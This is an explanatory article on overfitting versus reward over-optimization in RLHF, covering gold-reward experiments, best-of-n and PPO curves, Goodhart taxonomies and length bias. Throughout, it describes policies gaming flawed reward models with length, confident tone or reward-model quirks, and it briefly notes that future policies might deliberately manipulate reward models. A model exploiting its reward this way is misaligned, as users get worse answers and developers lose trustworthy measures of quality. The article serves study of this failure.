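# Over-optimization and overfitting: how a model can improve at a reward that was never right

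## What is the difference between overfitting and over-optimization?

Overfitting and over-optimization are two ways a machine-learning model can be worse than its training score suggests. An overfitted model has learned the particular examples it trained on and does less well on new examples of the same task. An over-optimized model can score just as well on new examples, but the score is only a proxy for what its makers wanted, and training has continued past the point where a higher score meant a better model. The two faults are hard to tell apart during training because the training score rises in both cases. A larger set of training examples can cure overfitting but may do nothing for over-optimization.

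### Training from human feedback

Developers usually split their examples into training data, which the model learns from, and held-out data, which they use only to measure the result. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called a policy. It acts and receives a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that earned a high reward more likely. A chatbot's action is its answer to a user's prompt, and nobody can write down a formula that scores how helpful an answer is.

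Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) avoids this problem by using a second model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes the procedure for summaries of Reddit posts. People compare two summaries of the same post and mark the better one. These labelled pairs are the preference data, and the researchers released 64,832 of them. They fitted a reward model to such pairs to score any summary, then used reinforcement learning to train the policy to write high-scoring summaries.

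The score has a definite meaning. If the reward model gives two answers the scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first answer is

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

The predicted probability that a rater prefers the first of two responses is 50% if their scores are equal, 73% if the first leads by one point, and 88% if it leads by two. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible. Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so a score of 4 means nothing on its own.

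The goal is what the makers want from the model, such as answers that help the user. They can seldom measure it directly, and they cannot measure it at every step of training. Training instead raises a substitute score, called the proxy, which in RLHF is normally the reward model's score. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that their reward model was imperfect because it had limited capacity and was trained on a small number of comparisons from a fairly narrow range of summaries.

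### Overfitting

A model overfits when it does better on its training examples than on new examples of the same task, scored by the same metric. The classic demonstrations in reinforcement learning come from video games, where a program can generate as many levels as researchers need.

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a simple platform game called CoinRun. The character starts at the far left of a level, a single coin lies at the far right, and there are obstacles in between. Collecting the coin earns a fixed reward and nothing else earns any. The researchers trained nine agents for the same length of time, eight of them on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels and the ninth on an unlimited supply. They then tested every agent on levels it had never met. Training and test levels came from the same generator, so any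 difference between the two scores could only come from the agent's familiarity with its own levels. The results for their basic network, averaged over five repetitions, include these:

| Training levels | Score on training levels | Score on new levels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.45 | 66.79 | 32.66 |
| 1,000 | 95.70 | 72.51 | 23.19 |
| 4,000 | 90.18 | 78.35 | 11.83 |
| 16,000 | 89.24 | 87.58 | 1.66 |
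| Unlimited | 90.87 | 90.04 | 0.83 |

The agent trained on 100 levels has the best training score but does worst on new levels, so anyone choosing by training score alone would have picked the worst agent for new levels.

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found much the same in mazes some months earlier. They trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes with a maximum reward of 2.1 per maze. Training rewards reached the optimum in every case, but rewards on new mazes varied widely. Agents trained on only 10 mazes consistently did badly on new ones. In a further experiment, the researchers randomly flipped the sign of the reward on objects in the training mazes. At a flipping rate of one half, there was no general rule about which objects to collect. Agents with small training sets still came close to the maximum reward in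 training, which they can only have done by memorizing the individual mazes.

In both studies the reward was right. The goal in CoinRun was an agent that collects the coin, and the score measured exactly that. Applying the same score to new levels was enough to reveal the whole problem.

### Over-optimization

Over-optimization means continuing to optimize a proxy after performance on the actual goal has peaked, so that the proxy still rises while performance on the goal falls. People usually summarize the reason with Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

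According to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (also known as The RLHF Book), a model that overfits becomes more accurate on the training data and less accurate on held-out data, but both figures measure the same task. In over-optimization, the model does get better at the proxy, while the proxy diverges from what users want. The model can handle new examples, but "the metric itself was never quite right." For example, a policy that has learned to write long, confident answers because they score well will write them for new prompts too.

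In *Lecture 9* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert adds that the proxy also improves on the validation set, which is kept out of training. Without this evidence, the disappointing result could be ordinary overfitting, in which the policy had merely learned which answers earn reward on its training prompts. When the same reward model scores the policy on held-out prompts, an overfitted policy loses much of its gain, while an over-optimized one keeps it.

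Lambert's chapter describes overfitting in two ways, one too loose and the other too strict. The looser description, which opens the chapter, is training on data too narrow for the later evaluations that test generalization. Those evaluations can differ from training in their scoring rule as well as their examples, and then a poor result could come from either overfitting or over-optimization. The two can be distinguished only if the metric stays fixed while the examples change. The stricter description requires held-out accuracy to get worse. Zhang and colleagues saw that happen in a few agents with small training sets, but for many others the test reward stayed level however long training went on. An agent that earns the maximum reward on old mazes but stays at a mediocre level on new ones has also overfitted, by the definition most researchers use.

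### Three scores and two gaps

Telling the faults apart takes three measurements of the same trained policy:

- the proxy score on training prompts,
- the proxy score on held-out prompts,
- the goal score on held-out prompts.

Between the first two scores only the prompts change. The fall from one to the other is the generalization gap, the same quantity as the last column of the CoinRun table. Between the last two scores the prompts stay the same and only the yardstick changes, and that difference is the proxy gap. The two add up to the total shortfall, the distance between what the training score promised and what users get:

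(proxy on training − proxy on held-out) + (proxy on held-out − goal on held-out) = proxy on training − goal on held-out.

The middle score cancels, so the sum is exact whatever the numbers are. But a team still needs that score to divide the total shortfall into its parts, because its training reward and its users' verdict give only the total.

The subtraction makes sense only if the proxy and the goal are measured on the same scale. Reward-model scores have no common scale with human ratings. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so subtracting a human rating of five out of seven from a reward of 3.2 is meaningless. Win rates put both on the same scale. For each prompt, the trained policy and the model as it was before this training each give one answer. The formula above turns the reward model's two scores into a predicted probability that a rater would prefer the trained policy's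 answer, and the average over all prompts is the proxy win rate. Counting every higher score as a full win would be simpler but would inflate the proxy, because real raters split on close pairs. People then judge the same pairs on the held-out prompts, and the goal win rate is the share of pairs in which they prefer the trained policy's answer. A model compared with itself has a win rate of 50%, so all three scores start at 50% and both gaps start at zero.

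People's judgments are only the nearest available measure of the goal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) note in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that raters sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they wanted. Comparison with those raters' judgments cannot reveal this further error.

Here is an invented example. Two training runs start from the same model and end with the same training score.

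| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy on training prompts | 80 | 80 |
| Proxy on held-out prompts | 60 | 79 |
| Goal on held-out prompts | 59 | 45 |
| Generalization gap | 20 | 1 |
| Proxy gap | 1 | 34 |
| Total shortfall | 21 | 35 |

Run A has overfitted. It gained 30 points on its training prompts but only 10 on new ones. The smaller gain is real, since the reward model predicts a win rate of 60 on new prompts and people's judgments give 59. Users are still better off with run A than with the starting model, but by much less than one would expect from the training score.

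Run B has over-optimized its proxy. It learned how to earn reward, and nearly all of what it learned carried over to new prompts. But people prefer the starting model's answers in 55 out of 100 comparisons, so the makers would have done better not to train it.

Checking these runs on held-out prompts makes the choice between them worse if the check uses only the reward model. The runs tie on the training score, but run B leads by 19 points on the held-out proxy, so even a careful team would release it. On the goal, run A leads by 14 points. Held-out data protect against overfitting because they supply new examples, but they don't protect against a fault in the score used to evaluate those examples.

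The gaps of one point are too small to interpret, because a win rate near 60 has a standard error of about 1.5 points when people judge 1,000 prompts. Gaps can even be slightly negative. With a stronger network and unlimited levels, Cobbe and colleagues measured 98.11 in training and 98.29 on new levels. A run can also overfit and over-optimize at the same time. Scores of 80, 65 and 48 would mean a generalization gap of 15 and a proxy gap of 17.

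The proxy gap has no standard sign convention. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models exploit flawed rewards, defines the gap for each answer as the true reward minus the proxy reward, so the gap is negative when the proxy reward exceeds the true reward.

### A widening gap and a falling goal

Run B shows a large proxy gap and also a goal score below its starting value. These are separate findings, and the second does not follow from the first. Suppose, again as an invention, that a third run passes through these checkpoints, all measured on held-out prompts:

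| Checkpoint | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 50 | 60 | 70 | 79 |
| Goal | 50 | 56 | 61 | 64 |
| Proxy gap | 0 | 4 | 9 | 15 |

The gap grows and the reward model's forecast becomes less reliable at every step, but users still gain each time. Stopping this run at checkpoint 1 because of the widening gap would leave them eight points worse off. If the last goal score had been 55 and everything else the same, checkpoint 2 would have been the best one to keep.

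The gap between the proxy and the goal can keep widening without the goal ever falling. Gao and colleagues work through the simplest case, in which the proxy equals the goal plus independent noise. Selecting answers for a high proxy score then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise, in proportion to how much each varies. If the goal and the noise are both normally distributed with equal variance, the goal rises by one point on average for every two points the proxy rises, and it never turns down. The goal peaks and then falls only if the proxy has some further defect.

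Authors nevertheless use the word over-optimization for both. Gao and colleagues introduce it for cases where optimizing too much against a learned model "hinders the true objective", which is a fall. When they compare policies of different sizes, however, they report "amounts of overoptimization" partly as the gap between the proxy score and the gold score, which comes from a larger reward model used in place of human raters. Other works use different criteria. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, a 2023 paper on combining several reward models, starts from the observation that optimizing a learned reward may not always improve outputs by true human preferences. In a recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the true preference "eventually saturates or decreases", so a plateau also counts. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment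 Algorithms* (2024) reserves the term for runs in which the expected reward rises while the quality of the outputs can fall.

It is best to reserve "over-optimization" for an actual fall in the goal score and to call the distance between the two scores a proxy gap. Lambert's definition supports this, since it requires the true objective to "get better, then get worse". This makes the terms slightly asymmetric, because a gap is enough for overfitting but over-optimization needs a decline. A team that finds a proxy gap knows that it can no longer take the reward at face value. To know whether it trained for too long, it needs goal scores from earlier checkpoints, or at least a final goal score below 50, as in run B.

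### How the wording came about

Some of the confusion between the two terms comes from the research literature. Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against an early version of their reward model, varying how hard each one optimized it by changing the size of a penalty on KL divergence, which measures, in units called nats, how far a policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. They then asked people to compare the policies' summaries with reference summaries written by the people who wrote the posts. Light optimization improved the summaries. Under heavier optimization, people's preferences dropped well below the reward model's predictions, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with those preferences. This is over-optimization in the strict sense, and the body of the paper uses that word for it, but the caption under the graph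 of the same result says that optimization "eventually overfits".

The caption's use of "overfits" makes sense if one thinks of the reward model as a kind of training set, with accidental features that the policy fits. But a policy can overfit in this sense and still have a generalization gap of zero, earning the same average reward on held-out prompts as on training prompts.

Two years later, Gao and colleagues used "overoptimization" in their title, and the word has since become a common name for the fault, with or without a hyphen. The older usage survives in places. Lambert cites the maze study by Zhang and colleagues to support a sentence about over-optimization, but that study's title and text are about overfitting, and its main experiments had no faulty reward. The 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues lists "benchmark overfitting" as a form of reward hacking.

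RLHF also involves two trained models, and either can overfit. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, give the failure at each stage its own name. "Reward overfitting" happens while the reward model is learning from the preference data, when its error on held-out comparisons can start to rise after a single pass through that data. "Reward overoptimization" happens afterwards, when the policy trains against the finished reward model and the true reward rises and then falls. So "the model overfitted during RLHF" can mean that the reward model memorized its comparisons, that the policy memorized its prompts, or, in the older usage, that the policy memorized nothing but became too good at earning the wrong reward.

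## How can quality fall while the reward rises, even on prompts the model has never seen?

Human ratings can show that a policy has become worse, as they did in the summarization experiment by Stiennon and colleagues. Tracing the whole rise and fall in quality takes far more ratings, because every stage of optimization needs its own set and the differences between stages are small. Gao and colleagues avoided the need for so many human ratings by replacing the raters with a large reward model. Later work on the shape of over-optimization starts from this experiment. Half of the experiment involved no training of the policy.

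### A reward model in place of the raters

The stand-in was a six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. Its score is the gold reward, which is correct by definition within the experiment. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the other 10,000 for testing. Each proxy approximates the gold model the way an ordinary reward model approximates human raters.

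The researchers then optimized a policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy in two ways. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, changes the policy's weights. Best-of-n draws n answers to a prompt from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold model could easily score the results of both methods. To make the scores comparable, the researchers shifted them so that the starting policy averages zero on every reward model, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one.

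Under both methods the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. This is a pattern in averages over many questions, and single questions can be erratic. On the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the gold score rose, fell and rose again. With a small proxy, the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The top answer out of 100 was a muddled sentence about a tornado, at 0.90 and −0.34, and the top answer out of 30,000 was about potholes, at 0.95 and 0.55.

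### The shape of the curve

Gao and colleagues fitted one formula to each method. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy. The average gold score R is then

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

with natural logarithms. A larger α means a faster climb at the start, and a larger β means that losses catch up sooner. The two methods have separate values of α and β, which also depend on the proxy.

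The curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β and its height is α²/4β. (α/2β is the distance at which the gold score is highest, though one caption in the paper gives it as the maximum score itself.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is β times that distance.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n:

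KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

To see why, we can give each possible answer a position u from 0 to 1, equal to the share of the policy's answers with a lower proxy score. A random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. The position of the best of n answers has density n·u^(n−1), which is concentrated near 1. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) over these best-of-n answers. This equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, and the average of log u is −1/n.

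With n = 1,000 the formula gives 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats. With n = 60,000 it gives 11.00 − 1.00 = 10.00 nats, so sixty times as many draws add only about four nats.

Here is the best-of-n curve with invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25:

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
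| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the gain in gold score comes from the first ten draws. The curve is flat around its peak at 147 draws, so continuing to 1,000 lowers the gold score only slightly, but by 60,000 draws a third of the gain is lost. The gold score would return to zero at d = 4, which takes about 24 million draws. This decline doesn't show up in the proxy score. An extra draw replaces the kept answer only if it scores higher on the proxy, so the average proxy score never falls as n grows.

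The reinforcement-learning curve falls more gently. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, which are also invented values, the gold score peaks at d = 2.72, or 7.4 nats, and returns to zero only at d = 7.39, or 55 nats.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold scores well up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain because it has an infinite slope at d = 0, which cannot be right. The researchers kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

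*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a theoretical explanation for the square root. It assumes that gold scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ and that the starting policy ignores reward. It proves that a policy within K nats of the starting one can then gain at most σ√(2K) on average. Best-of-n with a perfect reward model comes close to this limit. The best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the limit at the corresponding distance of 5.91 nats is 3.44. A gain proportional to d is therefore roughly the best possible. Real gold scores are only approximately normal, and on four prompts that the researchers examined, they were skewed towards the low end.

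Larger proxies did better in the 2022 experiment. As the number of parameters grew, β fell smoothly under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, while a single value of α fit every proxy size under reinforcement learning. KL distances are not comparable between the two methods, because reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same rise or fall in the gold score. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

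### Nothing for the policy to memorize

Memorization by the policy cannot explain the best-of-n curve. The policy is never trained on the reward, so its weights are the same at n = 60,000 as at n = 1, and every prompt is in effect a held-out one. The proxy stays fixed too. Only the strength of selection for a high proxy score changes along the curve, and enough selection lowers the average gold score.

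This argument applies only to the policy. The proxy learned from a finite set of comparisons, and whether its overfitting to them causes the decline is a separate question.

A second line of evidence comes from methods that change the policy's weights without using a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference data. For each pair of answers, it raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other, measured against the starting model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports experiments with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on about 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. The researchers trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, each with seven settings for how far the policy could move from its starting point. GPT-4 then compared the policies' summaries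 of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

Win rates on these unseen posts rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The decline often began before the end of the first pass through the data. Policies with a loose limit on KL divergence reached their best win rate about a quarter of the way through that pass, after roughly 23,000 comparisons, and then got worse. No comparison had been repeated by then, so repetition cannot be the cause. The timing is approximate because the researchers measured only four intermediate checkpoints per run. Some runs did not clearly decline, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no over-optimization.

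The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The data therefore confirm that the win rate rises and then falls, but they don't show which formula is right.

The training loss was a poor guide to quality in these runs, and a small example from the same paper helps explain why. Suppose one prompt has three possible answers. Raters have compared only the first two, and each won once. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy treats those two equally relative to the starting model. A policy can do this by giving each a probability of one half, or by giving both a tiny probability and almost always producing the third answer. The loss is the same in both cases, even if the third answer is terrible.

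### Noise alone opens a gap

A proxy can be wrong in several ways, and only some of them make quality fall. Independent noise, the simplest case from the previous section, only makes the proxy overestimate quality. Let X be the gold score of an answer and Z the noise, so the proxy score is X + Z.

The share of the gain that is real follows from a short calculation. The best straight-line prediction of X from the proxy score has a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of the proxy score. Because Z is independent of X, the covariance is Var(X), and the variance of the proxy score is Var(X) + Var(Z). The slope is therefore

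Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If X and Z are both normally distributed, the straight line gives the exact average of X at every proxy score. With equal variances, the slope is one half, as before. If the noise has a third of the gold score's variance, three quarters of the apparent gain is real. Gao and colleagues prove that nearly the same formula holds for non-normal noise that stays within a narrow range.

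David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant call this effect regressional Goodhart in their taxonomy. The slope is always positive, so noise of this kind cannot explain the measured fall in the gold scores. Either the proxies' errors were different, or something else also lowered the scores.

### Errors that grow where optimization leads

A reward model learns from the kinds of answers in its preference data. Optimization produces other kinds, which the reward model may score much less accurately. In the same taxonomy, this is extremal Goodhart.

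Suppose the true quality of an explanation with s worked examples is s − s²/16. Quality rises up to eight examples and then falls because the text becomes tedious. The preference data contain only explanations with up to three examples, and the reward model has learned to award 0.8 points per example. Within that range, its error never exceeds 0.15. At eight examples, the true quality is 4.0 and the reward model's score is 6.4. At twenty, they are −5 and 16.

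A policy trained on this proxy learns to add examples. Because the proxy's mistake concerns a feature of answers rather than particular prompts, the policy adds examples for new prompts as readily as for old ones. Quality can therefore fall on prompts the policy has never seen while the proxy score stays high. New comparisons would not reveal the mistake if their answers also contained only zero to three examples. In real systems, the best-known feature of this kind is length.

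Gao and colleagues expect this effect to account for most of the β term in their formulas, and they interpret the lower β in larger proxies as a gain in robustness. This is an interpretation of the curves, which they did not test by directly varying the proxies' errors.

### Rare errors of great size

Quality can also fall when the errors are independent of quality, if a few of them are large enough. The table below compares two invented proxies under best-of-n. True quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The first proxy adds normal noise with the same standard deviation. The second matches true quality exactly, except that it adds 20 points to one answer in 10,000, regardless of how good the answer is.

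| n | Normal noise: proxy | Normal noise: quality | Rare error: proxy | Rare error: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 14.2 | 1.6 |
| 60,000 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 21.2 | 1.2 |

The second proxy is far more accurate by the usual standard, error variance, which is 0.04 against 1 for the first. It also gives better answers up to 1,000 draws. But at 10,000 draws, the pool contains one overrated answer on average, and best-of-n picks such an answer whenever there is one, whatever its quality. Between 1,000 and 10,000 draws, the proxy score almost triples and quality drops by nearly half.

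If errors had a fixed size, the drop in quality would not last. With enough draws, many answers would get the 20-point bonus, and the best of those would be selected. But if errors follow a heavy-tailed distribution, more draws keep turning up larger errors. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as t grows. A normal distribution has a light tail. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, very high proxy scores come almost entirely from error, and the average quality of the selected answers falls back to that of a random answer.

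*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves related results for training with a penalty on KL divergence. If the error in the reward has a light tail, relaxing the penalty allows the best policies to become arbitrarily good. If it has a heavy tail, some policies get arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model. The penalty fails in the second case because a policy can get a huge reward from very few answers. For example, if the starting model gives an answer with a probability of one in a trillion, raising that probability to 1% increases the KL divergence by about 0.22 nats. If the answer's score is 1,000 points too high, the average reward rises by 10, while the other 99% of answers stay the same.

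"Catastrophic" in this sense means that all the benefit of training disappears. With independent errors, quality can fall back to its starting level but no lower. The curves in the 2022 experiment have no such lower limit, and run B in the previous section ended below its starting point. Quality can fall below its starting level only if the errors depend on what the answer is like, as in the example of the tedious explanation.

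Kwa and colleagues also searched existing reward models for extreme scores and found tails consistent with light-tailed error. This makes heavy tails a less likely explanation for the declines seen so far, and errors that grow with distance a more likely one. The result applies only to the reward models they tested, and they point out that heavy-tailed distributions are common in practice and may occur in future sources of reward.

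Light-tailed errors don't guarantee safety either if they are related to quality. For example, a reward model might score very good and very bad answers exactly but make normally distributed errors on mediocre ones, with a standard deviation of 2, while true quality has a standard deviation of 1. Almost all extremely high scores would then go to mediocre answers with large positive errors, because errors that large are more common than equally high true quality.

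### Do larger policies fall sooner?

Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same small proxy. The larger policy did not find the proxy's weaknesses faster, though a more capable policy might be expected to. It started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Results were similar with a much larger proxy, but two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

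In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, small models were the worst affected, and the 1-billion-parameter model began to over-optimize almost immediately. This need not contradict the earlier result. DPO has no separate reward model, so the policy's size limits how well it can represent the raters' preferences. This may be the same effect that appeared with larger proxies in 2022.

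In a third experiment, larger policies declined earlier. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write stories. At each step the policy wrote two new stories for a prompt, a reward model chose the better one in words, and DPO updated the policy. The gold model had 32 billion parameters and was trained on Reddit votes on stories. With a 4-billion-parameter reward model that wrote out its reasoning before choosing, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of the run of about 460 steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130, though the largest policy also had the highest peak. When the reward model chose without reasoning, larger policies did better.

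These peaks are measured in training steps, while the 2022 peaks are measured in KL divergence, so a larger policy might peak after fewer steps only because each step moves it further. The larger policy in the 2022 experiment moved less far in the same number of steps, which is evidence against that explanation. The KL records from the story-writing runs are too heavily smoothed to show whether the explanation holds there.

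### The gold reward is also a model

The main weakness of the gold-reward experiments is that the gold reward is itself a learned model that makes errors. In the riddle above, "A sponge" is the right answer, yet the gold model scored the answer about potholes higher. In one story-writing run, Raychev and colleagues found that 94% of the stories from the checkpoint with the highest gold rating began with the same line. A judge that sees only one pair of stories at a time cannot detect this repetition.

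Such errors can distort the curve in either direction. If the gold model and the proxy make the same mistake, a policy that exploits it raises both scores, and the measured decline appears too late or not at all. Gao and colleagues give correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not carry over to human raters. The gold model may also give low scores to unfamiliar answers that people would like, in which case part of the measured decline would not reflect a real loss of quality.

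The two replications from 2026 only partly reduce these doubts. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters from a different model family than their proxies, which makes shared blind spots less likely. They tested best-of-n with up to 8,192 draws on 128 prompts that the proxies had not trained on. They also repeated the work with noisy labels, a third of which differed from the gold model's ranking, whereas the 2022 labels had no noise. However, their formula describes the peak gold score, which grows slowly with the amount of preference data, and leaves out the decline that follows.

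Raychev and colleagues recorded this decline. In one run with a reasoning reward model, the policy's gold Elo, a rating computed from head-to-head comparisons, fell from 803 to 501. On the usual Elo scale, this means the gold model would rate a story from the peak above one from the end about 85% of the time. Averaged over eight runs for each kind of reward model, the rating fell 130 points from peak to end with reasoning and 60 without. These averages overstate the decline somewhat, because the peak is the highest of many noisy ratings and so is partly luck. A single gold model produced all the ratings. It matched 79% of held-out votes on human stories, but nobody has checked it against people's judgments of the stories that the policies wrote. A second judge compared 80 pairs of stories to see which kind of reward model trained the better policy. The result was inconclusive, and the comparison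 did not test the decline.

The best reason to believe that quality really falls is that the fall appears under very different judges: human raters for the 2020 summaries, the InstructGPT reward model in 2022, and GPT-4 in the direct-alignment experiments. An error peculiar to one judge would be unlikely to produce the same rise and fall with all three. Exactly where quality falls, and by how much, is much less certain because it depends on the judge.

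Gao and colleagues also warned that their formulas may break down for future policies that can deliberately manipulate a reward model. They considered their own policies too weak to do this.

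## Why do long, confident answers and reward-model quirks earn reward?

Optimizing against a reward model produces more of any feature that tends to accompany a high score, whether or not the feature is useful. Human raters like some of these features, such as length and a confident tone. Others, such as a needless apology, raise the reward model's score even though no rater asked for them. The same short calculation explains why both kinds become more common.

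### How a feature grows with the reward

Suppose training maximizes reward minus a penalty on KL divergence, and finds the exact optimum. The result is the starting policy with its probabilities reweighted. If an answer y to some prompt has the starting probability p₀(y) and the reward r(y), its new probability is

p(y) = p₀(y) · e^(βr(y)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p₀(y) · e^(βr(y)) over all answers, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Here β is the strength of optimization, unrelated to the β in the curves of the previous section. At β = 0 the policy is unchanged, and a weaker KL penalty means a larger β.

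Now let f be any feature of an answer that we can express as a number, such as its length, and let E[f] be its average under the new policy. Then

E[f] = Σ f(y) · p₀(y) · e^(βr(y)) / Z

dE[f]/dβ = E[f·r] − E[f] · E[r]

dE[f]/dβ = Cov(f, r).

The second line uses the quotient rule, where dividing the derivative of Z by Z gives E[r]. The third line is the definition of covariance. A feature therefore becomes more common as long as, among the current policy's answers, those with more of it tend to score higher.

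Suppose that, across answers to one prompt, the standard deviation is 1 point for reward and 40 tokens for length (a token is a word or part of a word), and their correlation is 0.7. Their covariance is 0.7 × 1 × 40 = 28, so the average answer at first grows by 28 tokens per unit of β. If length and reward are jointly normal, the covariance stays the same as β increases, and at β = 2 the average answer is 56 tokens longer and scores two points higher.

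Training lengthens answers equally regardless of why length correlates with reward. The reward model may score length directly, or it may score only the number of correct facts, which longer answers happen to contain more of. Longer answers after training are therefore not in themselves a sign of gaming.

The identity also describes how quality rises and then falls. If f is the reward, the covariance is a variance, which is never negative, so the average reward never falls. If f is the goal score, its average rises while its covariance with the reward is positive and peaks when that covariance reaches zero. Past the peak the covariance is negative, so the policy's answers with higher reward tend to have lower goal scores.

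In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a version for the total change from the starting policy. That change is Cov(f, e^(βr)) / Z, with the covariance taken over the starting policy's answers. For best-of-n, it is n · Cov(f, u^(n−1)), where u is again an answer's position in the starting policy's ranking by reward. The best-of-n formula describes the selection exactly, while the first formula applies to an ideal optimum that algorithms such as PPO only approximate.

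If a share p of answers has a feature and the rest lack it, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference in average reward between the two groups. A policy that never produces the feature can't learn it this way, however much reward the feature would earn, but a policy that produces it rarely still can. If every answer with the feature scores one point more than every answer without it, the odds of the feature grow by a factor of e^β. At β = 2, a share of 20% becomes 65%, and a share of 1% becomes 7%.

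### Length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports the most detailed measurements of how length affects reward. The researchers trained Llama models of 7 billion parameters with PPO on three kinds of preference data. WebGPT has human judgments of long answers to questions, Stack has technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD has conversations with machine-made labels. The researchers then sorted answers by length into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards before and after training within each bin, so that any remaining gain could not come from writing longer answers.

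They also repeated the training without a reward model, rewarding only closeness to a target length above the starting average. Simulated judges, built from OpenAI models, then compared each trained policy's answers with the starting model's on 500 held-out prompts.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Tokens per answer after training on the reward model | 230 | 257 | 94 |
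| Share of reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after training on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Tokens per answer after training on length alone | 118 | 252 | 98 |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer answers. This estimate is uncertain because few answers from before and after training were of similar length. With a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more and the share of the gain not due to length rose to 15%, but the total gain was only a quarter as large.

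The win rates are stronger evidence against the reward models. A reward based only on length did as well as one fitted to tens of thousands of comparisons, within the margin of error for 500 prompts. On WebGPT, its answers were half as long, so most of the 130 tokens that ordinary training added made little difference to the judges, even though they may be biased toward longer answers.

The preference data can explain only part of this. The WebGPT labels favour the longer answer in only 55.7% of comparisons, yet among eight answers to the same question, the reward model's scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues traced the difference to the way reward models learn. For most comparisons, the model's two scores stayed close together throughout training. Its confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly favoured the longer answer. Because length is easier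 to detect than accuracy or relevance, the model learned to favour it more strongly than the labels did.

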